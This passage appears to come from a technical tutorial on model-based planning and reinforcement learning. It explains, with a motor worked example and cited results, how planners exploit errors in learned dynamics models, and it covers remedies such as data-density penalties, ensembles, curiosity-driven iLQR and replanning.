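All the recorded actions lie between −1 and 1, so the model $\hat f(v,u)=v+u$ fits the data perfectly. The model is linear, so it has no curvature or linearisation error, and its Jacobian is correct throughout the data. The wheel starts at rest and should reach a velocity of 5. A planner that looks one step ahead and minimises $(v_1-5)^2$ chooses $u=5$. It predicts a cost of 0, but the real velocity is 1 and the real cost is 16. iLQR finds this plan in one iteration, and in its line search the cost under the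 model falls by exactly the amount the quadratic approximation predicted.

The curvature penalty makes this outcome more likely. At the edge of the data, it compares the model's output for an action of about 1.1 with the tangent at 1, which favours extrapolating in a straight line. Limiting the slope to its true value of 1 would change nothing. The bound behind PCC does not apply to this case because it assumes that the data cover every state and action.

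Restricting the planner to actions between −1 and 1 solves this example. With five steps available, it would apply an action of 1 each time and reach the target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists extreme actions as a symptom of extrapolation and suggests checking the action limits. But limits on single variables are not enough in general, because a robot's joint angles and torques can each be within their recorded ranges even when their combination is not in the training data.

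### Distance from the data

Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, relate model error to the distance from the data. Let $e(x)$ be the size of the error at a combined state and action $x$, let $x_c$ be the closest training point, and let $L_e$ be the Lipschitz constant of the error. In its simplest form, the bound is

$$e(x)\le e(x_c)+L_e\,\lVert x-x_c\rVert.$$

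In the motor example, the error is zero up to an action of 1 and then grows by 1 for each additional unit of action. At an action of 5, the bound is $0+1\cdot4=4$, which equals the true error.

$L_e$ is at most the sum of the model's Lipschitz constant and the real system's. Smoothing the model can reduce only the model's constant, whereas staying near the data reduces the distance that multiplies both. Suh and colleagues suggest estimating $L_e$ from differences in error between pairs of training points. For the motor, all these differences are zero, so the estimate would be zero and the resulting bound would wrongly certify the action of 5.

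### The denoising penalty

Boney and colleagues addressed the problem in the chemical reactor by penalising unfamiliar trajectories. Ideally, the planner would subtract $\alpha\ln p(w)$ from the cost, where $w$ is a short window of consecutive states and actions and $p$ is the density of such windows in the data. Densities are hard to learn in many dimensions, so they trained a denoising autoencoder instead. This network receives recorded windows with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and learns to restore the originals.

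A noisy window more probably came from a region with many recorded windows than from one with few, so the best guess moves it towards the denser region. The best possible denoiser $g$ satisfies

$$g(w)-w=\sigma^2\,\nabla\ln p_\sigma(w),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy data. The network's correction thus estimates the gradient of the log-density, and the planner minimises

$$J+\alpha\sum_\tau\lVert g(w_\tau)-w_\tau\rVert^2 .$$

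Suppose the motor's recorded actions are roughly normal with standard deviation 0.5, and the noise level is $\sigma=0.2$. The ideal correction is −0.14 at an action of 1 and −0.69 at 5, so the penalty is 25 times as large at 5. With a weight of $\alpha=1$, the planner still chooses 4.9, and $\alpha$ must be about 210 to bring the action down to 1. The right weight depends on the units of the cost. In their experiments, Boney and colleagues found that the weight and the noise level were among the most important settings.

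The squared correction can be zero even where the log-density is low. Suppose the recorded actions cluster at −1 and 1, because drivers always pass an obstacle on the left or the right. At 0, the corrections towards the two clusters cancel, so the penalty is zero even though the data contain no such action. A planner that used the correction itself as a gradient would move away from 0 towards one of the clusters. Boney and colleagues tried this version and saw no benefit, but their running and reaching tasks may not contain such gaps.

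They also argue that a planner will not exploit the denoiser's own errors, because the denoiser learns the gradient directly. This argument suits the gradient version better than the squared penalty, which is an ordinary network output that a planner can push down like any other.

On the half-cheetah, Boney and colleagues planned with three trained models for five episodes each:

| Planner | Return without penalty | Return with penalty |
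|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 12,967 |
| Adam | Failed | 12,796 |

The improvement for Adam is clear, but the gain for CEM is less certain. If the reported spreads of about 3,000 are standard deviations over the 15 episodes, the CEM gain is a little under two standard errors. On the cart-pole, where neither planner exploited the model, the penalty made no noticeable difference.

When the agent learned from scratch, the penalty produced a running gait within a couple of episodes, but progress stopped after about ten. Boney and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of exploration, because the penalty discourages unfamiliar trajectories that the model could learn from.

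Suh and colleagues estimate the same gradient and use it directly, starting with large noise and reducing it during the search. With large noise the gradient points towards the data even from far away, and with small noise it leads the plan close to recorded points. In a cart-pole swing-up, the plain planner left the region of the data and failed, while the guided one stayed inside and succeeded. Their method scored higher than pure imitation of the recorded actions on seven of nine standard tasks with fixed data sets, but on one walking task it scored 36 against 75 for imitation. Each planning iteration took one to two seconds.

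### Ensembles

Another approach is to train several models and see where their predictions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the system itself, which more data cannot remove. Differences between the networks represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. A single network's variance cannot replace these differences, because it can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs.

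PETS evaluates an action sequence by simulating 20 copies of the current state, each assigned to one of the networks, and averaging the rewards. CEM searches for the sequence with the highest average, and the agent replans after every action. PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a leading method that learns without a model, in fewer than 100 trials on each of four tasks. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times less data than PPO.

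Averaging over the networks in PETS makes their errors harder for the planner to exploit, even though PETS does not penalise disagreement between them. If the errors of five networks are independent and equally large, averaging divides the typical error by 2.2, and the planner's overestimate shrinks by the same factor. If half the variance of the errors is common to all five, the typical error falls by only 23 per cent.

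In Chua and colleagues' ablation of PETS, ensembles of networks that predict a variance did best on every task but the cart-pole, and single deterministic networks did worst. The choice of model mattered more than the method of propagating uncertainty through the rollout. Part of the ensembles' advantage may come from how long each network trained. When Boney and colleagues trained a single network for more passes after each episode, it did almost as well as PETS in the early episodes, even without their penalty.

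Methods for fixed data sets, such as MOPO, do penalise uncertainty. In a planner, this means replacing the running cost with

$$\ell(x,u)+\lambda\,D(x,u),$$

where $D$ measures uncertainty, for example as the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. *Dream-MPC* includes such a penalty in a gradient-based planner for latent world models, scaled to the size of the predicted values so that each task does not need its own weight.

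### What disagreement misses

Disagreement detects places where the data allow the networks to make different predictions, but it misses errors that the networks share. In the motor example, five linear models might have slopes of 0.98, 0.99, 1, 1.01 and 1.02. At an action of 5, their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.07, but their average is wrong by 4.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) measured this problem in a released model of a four-legged robot, whose ensemble of five predictors supplies a penalty for training policies. Over 100 predicted steps, the predictors' disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6 per cent of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated normal distribution. One cause is that the five predictors share most of their network. Another is that the code feeds the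 ensemble's average back to all five at every step, which keeps their predictions from drifting apart. When each predictor continued from its own output instead, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose to 33 per cent.

A larger $\lambda$ can compensate for a constant underestimate, but not for one that changes with the length of the rollout. Singh studied one robot and one gait and trained no policy, so it is unknown how much the miscalibration harms performance in practice.

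Low model uncertainty also does not make a plan safe. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) added a disagreement penalty to a planner steering a simulated robot among moving obstacles. Collisions rose from 26 to 34 per cent of 200 episodes. Chance could explain much of that rise, but the penalty did not make the robot safer. If the model predicts with little uncertainty that a plan will drive the robot into a wall, the penalty does not discourage that plan. Penalising small predicted distances to obstacles reduced collisions to 1 per cent. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and costs change abruptly.

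### Curious iLQR

Avoiding uncertainty preserves the model's ignorance. Bechtle, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Curious iLQR*, do the opposite and make iLQR favour uncertain outcomes, so that each execution teaches the model more. They learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process and replace the expected cost with

$$\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb E\,e^{\theta J}\approx\mathbb E\,J+\frac\theta2\operatorname{Var}J.$$

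A positive $\theta$ penalises variance, a negative $\theta$ rewards it, and $\theta=0$ gives ordinary iLQR. In the backward pass, the predicted covariance $\Sigma$ of the next state adds a term to each formula that involves the next step's $V$. For the action, with $\Sigma$ expressed in state coordinates,

$$Q_u=\ell_u+B^\top V_x'+\theta B^\top V_{xx}'\Sigma V_x',\qquad Q_{uu}=\ell_{uu}+B^\top V_{xx}'B+\theta B^\top V_{xx}'\Sigma V_{xx}'B.$$

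In the first worked example, the second action had $Q_u=2$ and $Q_{uu}=2$, which gave a change of −1. With $\theta\Sigma=-0.5$, these become 1 and 1.5, and the change shrinks to −0.67. With $\theta\Sigma=0.5$, it grows to −1.2. The curious planner, which has a negative $\theta$, therefore makes a smaller correction to bring an uncertain state towards the target. These formulas use the variance along the nominal trajectory but not its derivative, so they do not compute which actions would lead to more uncertain states, and exploration comes instead from controlling the state less tightly where the model's predictions are uncertain.

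Bechtle and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with seven joints. The arm had up to eight attempts to come within 10 centimetres of a target, and the model was retrained after each one. Curious iLQR succeeded in all 12 runs, needing 3.5 attempts on average, while ordinary iLQR succeeded in six. Ordinary iLQR then used the learned models to plan for five new targets. It still missed by an average of 26 centimetres with the models learned with curiosity, compared with 70 centimetres with those learned without it.

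Curiosity slows the planner early on. In a simulation with a two-joint arm, the ordinary planner appeared to reach its first target in the second round, and the curious one in the third. The curious planner then reached a second target immediately.

Seeking uncertainty makes sense if the agent can act again, retrain its model, and tolerate a bad attempt. Avoiding uncertainty is better when the data set is fixed or a single mistake can damage the plant, because nothing learned from the attempt will make up for a bad result. In the motor example, the agent can learn from trying action 5 once and lose little, unless the trial burns out the motor.

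An agent should seek out only the uncertainty that more data can reduce. Chua and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot separate this uncertainty from inherent randomness may keep returning to places that are merely random. The variance in Curious iLQR includes measurement noise, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that ensemble variance also mixes the two.

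Recent work continues in both directions. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) plans with CEM in a latent world model and uses disagreement between sampled futures to guide exploration. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several policies on fixed data with different degrees of optimism under uncertainty, then chooses between them in each state once the agent can collect more data.

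### New data and replanning

Even without curiosity, a planner that exploits its model's errors produces useful data. If it executes the action of 5 and the wheel reaches a velocity of 1, the new transition contradicts the model's prediction exactly where the planner relied on it. PETS and the agent of Boney and colleagues retrain their models on their own trajectories after every episode, and Online World Modeling does the same for latent world models.

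Trying the plans that the model rates highly corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because the agent never tries the plans that the model underrates. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot will fall whenever it jumps, the agent will never jump, and the model will receive no data about jumping.

The model must also be flexible enough to fit the new data. Suppose a strong curvature penalty keeps the motor model a straight line through zero, and the agent adds the new transition to 100 evenly spread ones. The slope that best fits the data drops from 1 to 0.66. The model is still wrong for an action of 5, where it predicts a velocity of 3.3, and it is now wrong for small actions too.

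Replanning uses the newly measured state to compensate for the model's error, but it doesn't correct the model. In the motor example, the controller first applies 5 and reaches a velocity of 1. It then measures the remaining gap at each step and applies 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the wheel reaches its target after five steps even though the model is still wrong. Replanning fails if the wheel has to reach 5 at the fifth step and the cost function favours standing still until then. The controller waits for four steps because the model predicts that a single push will be enough, and no steps are left when it measures the shortfall.

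AdaJEPA combines the two by updating the world model during the task. It trains on the most recent executed transitions before each replanning step and restores the original model after the task (*Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, 2026). To examine what these updates change, Niu, Chen and colleagues (*What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, 2026) tried several actions from the same state in an object-pushing task. They split the prediction error into an offset common to all the actions and a part that depended on the action. Correcting the common offset alone gave 91 per cent of AdaJEPA's improvement in planning.

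The earlier finding that shared errors barely affect how plans rank applies to errors in the plans' values, since adding the same error to every value leaves their order unchanged. A shared error in predicted positions can still change which plan is chosen. If the model predicts every final position 2 units too far to the right, the planner chooses a plan that ends 2 units to the left of the goal. The agent can measure such an offset by executing a few actions, but these reveal little about actions it has not tried.

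Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, keep the model fixed and constrain the search. In one example from PushT, CEM found a plan with a lower latent cost than the expert's (4.40 against 4.75), but its largest action was 2.3 times the expert's. Their planner starts from the output of a network trained on recorded actions, checks the predicted end state with a decoder as well as in latent space, and clips actions to the allowed range. Average success on four tasks rose from 77.5 to 94.8 per cent. The planner also receives a numerical description of the goal, which the baseline lacks, so the gain cannot be attributed solely to the constraints on its actions.

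### Smoothness and staying near the data

No experiment appears to combine the curvature penalty with a penalty on unfamiliar trajectories or on disagreement. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) provides the closest evidence that one kind of remedy can replace the other. On five simulated robots, a single deterministic model did at least as well as an ensemble of seven once training also smoothed the value function. On the simulated walker, the single model took 45 hours instead of 60. The paper argues that an ensemble's varied predictions smooth the value function as a side effect, so smoothing it directly can achieve the same result.

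That substitution has limits. The agents kept collecting new data, which corrected the model wherever the policy went. The smoothing was also applied to the value function rather than the dynamics. Finally, a single model gives a planner no measure of disagreement between models to avoid or seek.

For planning with a fixed model, staying near the data and smoothing the model mostly complement each other. A ripple or sharp fold in the model can still mislead iLQR when the plan stays near the data, and smoothing doesn't make the model account for the motor's limit. Both remedies help just outside the data, where a straight continuation is often a better guess than the erratic output of an unconstrained network. At an action of 1.2, for example, the straight line is wrong by only 0.2.

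Curvature regularisation can interfere with using ensemble disagreement to detect model error. A strong curvature penalty pushes every network in the ensemble towards a straight-line extrapolation, so the networks may agree more far from the data without being more accurate. A penalty based on data density avoids this problem because it does not depend on the dynamics model's predictions.

The penalty has to be smooth if the planner uses its derivatives. Suh and colleagues found that the disagreement of a small ensemble can have local minima far from any data. On the cart-pole with the same kind of ensemble penalty, CEM eventually found better plans than Adam, probably because Adam got stuck in such minima. iLQR would have a similar problem because it uses the penalty's first and second derivatives.
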